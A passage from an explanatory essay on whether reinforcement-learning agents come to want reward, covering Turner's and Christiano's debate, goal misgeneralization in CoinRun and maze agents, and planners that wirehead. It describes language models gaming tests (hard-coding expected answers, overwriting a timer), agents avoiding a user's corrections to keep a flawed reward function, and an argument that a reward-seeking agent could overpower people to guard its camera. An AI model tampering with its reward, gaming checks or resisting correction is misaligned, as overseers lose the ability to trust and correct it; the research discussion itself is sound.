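Christiano's main objection is that this equality almost never holds in practice, because people make mistakes when they give rewards. Suppose that in 5 rooms out of 100 the robot cannot reach the can, but the person will press the button if the robot pushes the trash behind a sofa. A robot that only wants trash in the can earns 95 presses, and one that does whatever it expects to bring a press earns 100. Long enough training should favour the second. Christiano accepts that this is not a proof, because gradient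 methods do not always find the policy with the highest score. One reason they might not, according to Byrnes, is that engineers often add terms to the training that favour some policies over others for reasons unrelated to reward.

The example shows that flawed rewards count against a simple desire to put trash in the can, but not that they favour a desire for reward in particular. A robot that wanted the room to look clean to the person would also earn 100 presses, and it would have no interest in pressing the button itself. Training could distinguish this robot from one that wants reward only if it included cases where reward comes when the room doesn't even look clean, which the robot rarely or never meets.

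Christiano also doubts that people are good evidence for Turner's view. Human brains do much besides learning from reward, so something else might explain why people do not live for their reward signals. He thinks people care quite strongly about having healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would make them care more.

### Not wanting reward and not wanting anything

Turner claims only that trained agents will not mainly want reward, though his title can easily suggest that they want nothing. On his account, training can produce a robot that intelligently pursues clean rooms, and that aim is its reason for leaving the button alone. A robot without aims would have no such reason, and would leave the button alone only until some accident led it to press it. In a later comment, Turner writes that he no longer expects networks to have aims of their own in this way, and that the most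 important AI systems will be language models combined with tools. His argument about the button does not depend on these predictions.

Turner also expects intelligent agents to care a little about reward. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the reward signal, this would be the choice a reward optimizer makes. Turner admits that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction errors, but he doubts that they are the same. Berridge and Robinson's finding that rats still liked sugar after losing nearly all their dopamine gives his doubt some support.

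The theories of desire differ on whether the robot wants the trash put away. The action theory implies that it does if it looks for another can when the usual one is full. The original reward theory does not easily imply this, because the reward depends on the person's perception of the trash, not the robot's. Pober's revised theory requires an expectation of reward, which plain REINFORCE does not give the robot. Turner's claim that the robot could care about trash therefore depends on something like the action theory.

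### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can treat every goal as maximising reward, which seems to conflict with Turner's view. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then list five axioms.

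The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. *Independence* requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* requires that if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to chocolate, some lottery between the apple and chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

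Preferences that satisfy these axioms fit a utility function, but the value of a step may still depend on everything that happened before it. The usual kind of reward function looks only at the latest step. The fifth axiom makes this possible. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ that give utilities by this rule:

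u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose a history in which the robot tidies a room has a utility of 10, and one in which it makes a mess has a utility of 4. If the robot recharges first in each, with a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the utilities become −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, so the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4.

Some goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose the designer wants the robot to use different bins in two rooms and does not care which it uses first. Whichever bin the robot uses in the first room, the other is better in the second. But in the rule above, the first step can only shrink the difference between the two continuations, not reverse it. A reward function that depends only on the latest step therefore cannot express this goal, although the designer can solve the problem by recording in the state which bin the robot used first. *Three Dogmas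 of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan 2024) also questions completeness, since some people think that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared.

Turner can accept the theorem. Bowling and colleagues allow the preferences to belong to the designer, and in that case the theorem implies only that some reward function ranks policies as the designer does. If the preferences belong to the agent, we can describe the agent as maximising some reward function, but it need not be the one used to train it. For example, a robot that cared only about trash would maximise a function that gave 1 for trash in the can and 0 for pressing the button.

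Turner disagrees more directly with Sutton and Barto's textbook. In a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto describe the agent as "always trying to increase" its reward. This fairly describes the training algorithm, which changes the policy in whatever direction seems to bring more reward, but the policy it produces may be trying to do something else. Some of the disagreement may come from using "agent" for both.

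Turner also denies that reward functions usually express how good outcomes are. For example, designers often give a robot small rewards for moving towards the can because this speeds up learning, not because they value the movement. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since it shows only that a reward function *can* express a designer's goal, not that the functions people actually write do.

### Scoring highly in many situations

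Christiano makes another argument in a discussion with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Soares says a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps returning to some target whatever obstacles it meets. Christiano thinks this definition is too broad. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways round any obstacles, but it will do the same for Y if asked. The wants that matter for AI risk are those that people cannot change just by asking for something else.

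However, Christiano regards it as close to a tautology that a system getting high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to have wants of this more serious kind. It may want reward, something that consistently accompanies reward, or something that getting reward consistently helped it achieve during training.

Turner could agree, since clean rooms and reward occur together in the robot's training. The two disagree more about what happens as training becomes more varied. A robot that only clears trash can do well by wanting clean rooms. If it also has to solve mazes and write sonnets, it needs either a separate aim for each job or one aim that covers them all, and reward is an obvious candidate. In 2022, Turner accepted that varied tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, but he argued that a robot with separate aims would earn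 just as much reward. A general aim of doing what people ask would also cover most of the jobs.

*Physics of RL* (2026) explores this question with a mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task by whether it reasons about how to get reward. The proportions of the two kinds of attempt change roughly as in the button calculation, with two ways of thinking in place of two actions. Each way of thinking also becomes more effective with practice, and practice on one task carries over to similar tasks.

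When a language model is trained on a single task, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it is more effective at the start and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also become dominant without that initial advantage if it improves much faster. Training on many tasks gives it an extra advantage if skill at working out what earns reward transfers well between tasks and task-specific tricks transfer poorly. In that case, enough variety in training will make reasoning about reward dominant even if the model hardly ever does it at first. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed.

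This result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill. Nobody has yet measured whether this is true in the training of large language models. One reader objects that the model leaves out the effort such reasoning takes. *Physics of RL* also counts reasoning about reward as a means to something else, so a language model dominated by such reasoning might still not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

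A model's starting point may matter as much as the variety of tasks it trains on. According to *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it tries first, because strategies that succeed early get used more and are strengthened further. This supports Turner's claim that a reward function does not determine what a model will care about. It also means that a model that starts out thinking about reward may continue to.

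### A learner inside the learner

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects instead that even if a policy-gradient method does not plan or pursue anything, the policy it trains may be an algorithm that does.

His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops the training and switches the reward to the other lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely, as the frozen corridor program would. The experimenter could instead use the same method to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and give it its past rewards as input. If the reward often switches levers during training, this network learns to follow it. Even after training has stopped and its parameters no longer change, it responds to a new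 switch by pulling the wrong lever a few more times and then changing to the other.

The network behaves as if it were calculating the probability that the levers have swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and before any failures the chance that they have just swapped is 1%. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after three failures, when staying with the same lever is still best. After four failures they are 256 to 99, and changing levers is best. REINFORCE doesn't do this calculation, but a network that does something equivalent gets more reward, so REINFORCE's updates tend to produce such a network.

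Gwern concludes that a training method that does not pursue reward may still produce systems that do. He seems to be right. His conclusion also fits Turner's point about evolution, since in both cases we cannot infer a trained system's aims from a description of what trained it.

The example is less decisive about what the network wants. Its rewards are part of its input, so it can use them as evidence about which lever is better, as the gambler at the slot machines does. If someone turned off the reward function and typed in the same numbers by hand, the network would behave the same way. It therefore pursues a high number in its input, which always matched the reward signal during training. That is much closer to wanting reward than wanting clean rooms would be. But the network chooses only between levers, and nobody has offered it reward without the task. For the robot, the example shows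 that much depends on whether it can see or hear the button presses. If it can, and if what leads to a press keeps changing, it has good reason to watch or listen for them.

### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were well known for cheating at programming tasks. A model asked to write a function that passes certain tests might write code that just returned the answers the tests expected. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong, and he replied in a follow-up published on 19 December 2025.

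He argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend, like the robot that hides trash behind the sofa. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's original essay was about the second, but nearly all known cases are of the first. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) describes a common definition of reward hacking as undesired behaviour that scores highly on the reward function used in training. Applying this definition requires knowing how a model was trained, and the definition does not mention what the model wants.

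Turner does withdraw one argument. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main aim only if thoughts about reward gained strength early in training, before the system knows about reward. People, for example, come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model reads a vast amount of text before its reinforcement learning begins, and much of it discusses reward. This also weakens his comparison with the blue wall, because the model has read that AI systems pursue reward but nothing similar about blue walls. Turner explains that in 2022 he mostly had robots with reward buttons in mind, and he had said at the time that he had not analysed language models.

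He now considers reward optimization more likely than he used to, for three reasons. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. A model may also have learned from its training data that intelligent AI systems always try to get reward, and may act accordingly once it regards itself as one. Finally, language models have turned out to be easier to give chosen aims than he expected, and someone could simply tell a model to pursue reward.

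Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer, and he has published a test for being wrong. He will accept a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication that describes a system trained by reinforcement learning and meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, the system chooses reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
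- The behaviour comes from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of a system doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function or stored values or by deceiving the process that assigns reward, and does not merely find an unintended way to do the task.

His second prediction is that even if this happens, reinforcement learning alone will not be the cause. To refute that as well, researchers would have to reproduce the result in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after removing stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or trace it convincingly to the training dynamics. A model that became a reward optimizer because of the text it was trained on would refute only the first prediction.

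The third condition makes the test harder to meet than the 2022 definition, which required only that the system choose reward over the task. Turner has reason to add it, since the same behaviour can have different motives. Even a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, seeking reward as a means, or seeking it for its own sake. But tampering does not settle the motive either, because a system might take control of its reward to protect some other aim, as Pope's remark about the button suggests.

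It is also unclear where the reward function begins. In one case, a model asked to make a function run as fast as possible overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. If the timer is part of the reward function, this is tampering. Byrnes would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the trick specification gaming. The corridor program raised a similar problem about where the learner ends. Whether a model such as OpenAI's o3 meets Turner's test may depend partly on where one draws the boundary.

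## The game-playing agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin

As Turner argued, reward cannot favour the pursuit of one thing over another if the two always occur together in training. An experimenter has to separate them after training to find out which one the agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simple video game.

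### Moving the coin

The game, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many different ones and cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

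Langosco and colleagues trained a network on such levels with PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods Turner's essay is about. The network saw only pixels and learned to reach the coin reliably. They then moved the coin to other random places the character could reach and ran the network without further training. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

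An agent that ignores coins will still collect some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have collected the coin slightly more often only because it was better at staying alive. Without the baseline, a success rate near 60% could have been mistaken for evidence of a moderate interest in coins.

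The agent missed the coin much less often in the test when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication that spread the training coins over the last fifth of each level. That agent went on to find coins anywhere.

This bears on Christiano's disagreement with Turner over small differences in reward. If the coin is moved in 2% of the training levels, an agent that always runs to the end will still collect about 99% of the coins, because it will bump into roughly half of the moved ones. Training nevertheless favoured agents that went for the coin, as Christiano would expect. But a coin is easy to see, and other cases fit his view less well. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, agents kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area during training.

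### What the agent wanted

Langosco and colleagues use the term *behavioral objective* for the reward function that an agent appears to maximise. They thought their agent's behavioral objective was to move right, but it could also have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. To check, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

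The critic's value estimates suggest a different answer. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall, but the actor then moved the character past that spot. This can happen when the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose an action, as in the corridor program. On Pober's theory, the CoinRun agent wants to be at the wall, where it expects reward. The action theory implies at most that it wants to move right. On the original reward theory, it probably wants nothing, because the reward depended on the game's own record of the coin, and the agent's representation of the coin seems to have played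 little part in it.

Moving right is an odd thing to want because it is an action, not a result, and an agent that does it whatever the circumstances resembles Radioman. But this agent does more than repeat one movement, since it gets past new obstacles in levels it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish such an agent from what they call a device. They compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing a reward function, averaged over many possible functions, with how probable the path would be if a fixed policy with no aim had produced it. If the path is more probable under the first assumption, they count the behaviour as goal-directed.

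In a small grid, this method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also measures only how well a reward function summarises a path, so its results are evidence of desire only if desiring something is little more than following a path that a reward function summarises well.

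### What training leaves open

More training on the original levels could not have taught the agent whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level, because no level separated the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term *distinguishing levels* for those in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behaviour. Adding such levels would still leave other features that always appear together. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

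When two features accompany the same rewards, something other than those rewards must determine which one an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to find one coloured shape in a maze and, in most cases, then a second. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores given to each object based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

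These agents generally went by shape more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. Which feature matters more may therefore depend on the particular objects and network. Brown and Young model the process by treating the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the rewarded object to a target level, and the more salient features take a larger share of the increase. If each feature has a salience s, and training on one feature does not affect the others, their formula reduces to:

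change in a feature's value = (target − object's present value) × s² / (sum of s² over the object's features)

Suppose the target value is 5, shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1. An agent that starts with no values and trains on a red cross will value crosses at 4 and red at 1. If it then trains on a red plus sign, it already values that object at 1, so only 4 is missing. The plus shape gains 3.2 and red gains 0.8, while the cross keeps its 4. The agent now values a red plus sign at 5 but a red cross at 5.8, so it will tend to prefer its old target to its new one.

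Brown and Young found that values from the first stage of training persisted, and that already valuing one feature made it harder for an agent to learn to value new ones. Their full model, which had 57 fitted parameters, predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well.

### Learning history and present behaviour

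Some theories hold that what a state is about, or what goal an agent has, depends on how the agent learned. Dretske's criterion does not settle whether the goal is the coin or the wall, because both correlated equally well with the agent's position at the end of a level. A historical account could appeal to what caused the reward. Removing the coin from a training level would have removed the reward, whereas removing the wall would have made no difference. On this account, the agent's goal would be the coin, and running past it would be a mistake, as the word "misgeneralization" implies. Butlin's account would also count this as a failure, because the function of the learning process was to promote reward.

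But this account may describe what the agent was supposed to do better than what it wants. It implies that an agent that runs past coins and one that goes out of its way for them have the same goal, because coins caused the reward in both cases.

An account based on present behaviour can distinguish them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

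Suppose the game now gave the coin to any character that stood still. An agent that ran only to get the coin would no longer need to run. But the CoinRun agent cannot know about the new rule, and letting it learn the rule from reward would change the policy the experimenters wanted to test. Ward and colleagues make intentions depend on an agent's beliefs about what causes what, and it is doubtful that this agent has any. Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem in rats.

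### Devaluing the outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or only because past rewards have strengthened the habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between these explanations by changing the value of the food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an equally strong aversion to the other food. They created each aversion by pairing eating the food with illness from lithium chloride, as Berridge and Robinson later did.

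In the test the rats could press the lever, but no food came. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group did. They could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, since it led to nothing. They seem to have combined two things they already knew, that pressing brought this food and that the food was now bad.

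The corridor program would fail this test. It would still press the lever as readily as before if it learned at the cup, without passing the lever again, that juice now brought a reward of −1. Some rats also failed in a follow-up experiment. Those that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but those that had made 500 did not. Psychologists call behaviour that survives devaluation a *habit*. Shea (2008) describes an immediate response to devaluation as the signature of the goal-directed system.

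Experimenters still use the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment in which mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavoured drink they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

An animal could pass the test without working through the consequences of its actions. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a learner with a *successor representation* could also do it. Such a learner stores how often it can expect to visit each later place from the place it is in now. In the corridor, it would store M(lever, juice) = 1 and calculate:

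V(lever) = M(lever, juice) × r(juice)

If the reward for juice drops from 1 to −1, the lever's value drops at once. But if the lever starts to lead somewhere else, M is out of date, and the learner will keep pressing until it has relearned M. So to distinguish this learner from a planner, an experimenter has to change what leads to what, as well as what is rewarding.

Rats sometimes need to taste a food again before its new value affects what they do. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar solution. Half of the rats pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After a single session with sugar, the experimenters injected half of the rats with lithium chloride immediately, to put them off the sugar,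 and the other half six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats, but the two groups did not differ in the first action. In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and those that tasted the sugar again before the test performed the first action less than those that tasted only water.

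This fits Pober's view that desire depends on expected reward. Before the second taste, the sugar would have disgusted the rats, yet they still performed the first action needed to get it, like Homer unwrapping his Milky Way. Balleine and colleagues think that a separate, Pavlovian process controls the action closest to the food, which would explain why that action changed sooner.

A similar test for a trained policy would need an action that comes well before the reward. Suppose an agent learns to press a switch that opens a door with a coin hidden behind it. The experimenter then puts the agent in an empty room with a coin and trains it to avoid coins. She then stops training and returns the agent to the switch. If it presses less than a control copy trained to avoid some other object, its pressing depended on the value of the coin. The control is needed because any extra training changes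 parameters that the network also uses elsewhere. Even the agent that went for moved coins might fail this test, since moving a coin shows only that the agent responds to the coin's position.

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game comes close to a test of this kind. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. If it had wanted keys only to open chests, it should have stopped collecting them once it had enough.

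### A network that tracks the cheese

In all these tests, researchers infer what an agent wants from what it does. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a study that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

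Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was shorter, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps.

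About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, high activity marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with that from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes divided changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same position.

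They then set one of the 32,768 numbers in that part of the network, located in one channel, to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number. The mouse was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have other ways of tracking cheese.

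This is better evidence of an aim than anything in CoinRun, because the same internal activity tracks a target and guides movement towards it. It also fits Stalnaker's version of the action theory, because the edit changes where the network registers the cheese and the mouse then moves as if that information were true.

However, the channels seem to work more like perception than desire. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector often made the network behave as though it could not see the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. If the vector represented how much the network wanted cheese, adding it should have had some effect.

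### Plans and goals inside later agents

More recent work has found plans as well as targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, without having been given a model of the game. The experimenters found internal representations of the agent's plans and edited them to try to make it carry out different ones. Edits to the agent's planned route succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for control edits. Edits to the planned routes of boxes succeeded 56% to 81% of the time.

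Another Sokoban study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes a network that could not solve a very large level because its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the experimenters adjusted its weights to stop the fading, it solved the level. A policy trained without a model can therefore learn to use information about which steps lead where, information that the actor in the corridor lacked.

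*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues against looking for goals inside networks at all. It reports training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier failed. The paper suggests this is because so many different weights can serve the same goal that networks do not encode goals directly. This is a good reason not to expect every network that pursues cheese to have the same 11 channels. It is a weaker objection to the maze and Sokoban studies, which examined activity while an agent was acting and then changed that activity to see what the agent would do.

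The evidence is less clear for language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. From the model's internal activity they could decode a rough map, which on average put the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, so many of the model's mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. But changing the activity in a single layer, which had altered the maze network's moves, did not alter the language model's. Arghal and colleagues had to change all the layers at once.

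This model also sometimes collected keys it didn't need. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned its rewards by collecting keys, but a language model could learn this association from text without receiving a reward for a key.

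## Planners and self-graders that can reach their own reward signal

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes got their aims, if they had any, from training, and researchers had to infer them afterwards. A planner can be easier to interpret because it scores the predicted results of each plan by a rule, which researchers can read if a designer wrote it. A small difference in the rule can determine whether a capable planner does its task or *wireheads*, which means raising its reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers wanted the signal to measure. The word comes from the experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

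### One line of difference

Suppose a cleaning robot can rewrite its own reward function. Let R_t be the reward function that will be running at time t, and R_now the one running at present. Let s_t be the state of the world that the robot predicts for time t if it follows a certain plan. Two planners could score the plan as follows:

signal planner: expected sum of R_t(s_t) over all future times t

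current-function planner: expected sum of R_now(s_t) over all future times t

The signal planner adds up the rewards it expects to receive. The current-function planner makes the same predictions but judges them all by its present reward function. Suppose that function gives 10 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, and the robot has time either to clean the room or to rewrite the function so that it always returns 100:

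| Plan | Signal planner's score | Current-function planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function | 100 | 0 |

The signal planner rewrites the function, while the current-function planner cleans the room. Both correctly predict that tampering would produce a signal of 100, but the current-function planner still scores a future with a dirty room at 0.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the second design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls the first kind of agent "hedonistic" and the second "realistic". *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not change its values if it judges changes to itself by its present values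 and makes only those changes it expects to be strict improvements.

On the action theory, the signal planner clearly wants its reward signal. It predicts the signal, does whatever would raise it, and would look for another way if the first one failed, so it does what Butlin thinks may reasonably count as acting for reasons. It is also a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. This does not refute Turner, because he was discussing what policy-gradient training produces, whereas a designer chose this planner's aim. On the original reward theory, it is unclear whether the planner wants the signal, because it could behave this way without learning anything more.

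### Rocks and diamonds

A current-function planner does not want the signal, but it may want to keep its current reward function, which matters if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and 1.

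A signal planner's best plan is to set both rewards to 1 and collect everything. What a current-function planner does depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it predicts that after the correction it would collect diamonds and clear away the rocks, it avoids the user, because that future scores badly by its present function. It leaves the switches alone and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though it would follow its present function forever, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects it on the way and it collects diamonds.

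These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues note that if others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

They also describe a design that treats the user's corrections as evidence about the reward function the designers intended. If such an agent trusts the user, it visits her as soon as possible, because it will do better once it knows what to collect. However, the designers must specify how corrections relate to what the user really wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. It might also value information so much that it forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

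### Fooling the reward function

A current-function planner resists tampering with its reward function, but it may still tamper with the function's input. Suppose the function scores images from a camera. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean room over the lens, its current function will score the image 10, the same as if it had cleaned the room, and taping up the photograph may take less time. Both planners would then have a reason to do it.

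Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this kind of tampering with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They argue that a reinforcement learner that plans to maximise reward will use the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it could get without using the box. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P. Not using it brings at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since in a world without a box the agent might get full reward by ordinary means. The first figure is larger when

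P > 1/(2 − r)

With an r of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds two thirds. With an r of 0.9, it may not use the box until P reaches about 91%, because it has less to gain.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box if its goal concerns only what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's setup, the goal's value halves with each step of delay. If the real task takes 10 steps and three fake observations would satisfy the goal, the box is the better choice once its probability exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. An agent that seeks correct predictions will also use the box, to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has made up.

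An agent can therefore wirehead without caring about reward. The goal-seeking agent deceives itself because its goal is defined over observations, which it can fake. *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead. A robot that knows it has covered its camera with a photograph would still represent the actual room as dirty, so it would give that plan a low score.

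### A planner that has to find out where reward comes from

Unlike the robot in the first example, which already knew how its signal worked, the planner that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider has to find out. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in a 2022 article in The Decoder. A magic box displays an accurate measure, from 0 to 1, of how good the world is, and a camera shows this number to an agent that tries to maximise it. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

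Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step by improving the world and has 1,000 steps left. If reward depends on what the camera sees, the agent could earn 1 a step by showing it a piece of paper, or about 400 more in total. If testing this gives up at most one step's reward, the test is worthwhile when the probability of the camera hypothesis is above 0.6/400, or 0.15%. An agent that cared only about the next few rewards would have much less reason to run the test.

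In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on Hear This Idea, Cohen lists the argument's assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and understand the value of testing them. It must not regard the camera hypothesis as far less plausible from the start, and the test must take little effort. A chess program would probably fail the plausibility requirement, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than any theory about the computer that runs the game. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about the value of testing. It judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any of its plausible hypotheses, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad, so it tends to avoid unfamiliar experiments.

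If the agent can also overpower people, Cohen and Hutter think the result would be disastrous, because the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from people, asteroids and anything else that might damage it, and would leave none for us. Ring and Orseau reach a related conclusion about a reinforcement learner with a delusion box, in a world that can alter the learner's code. In the special case they analyse, the learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

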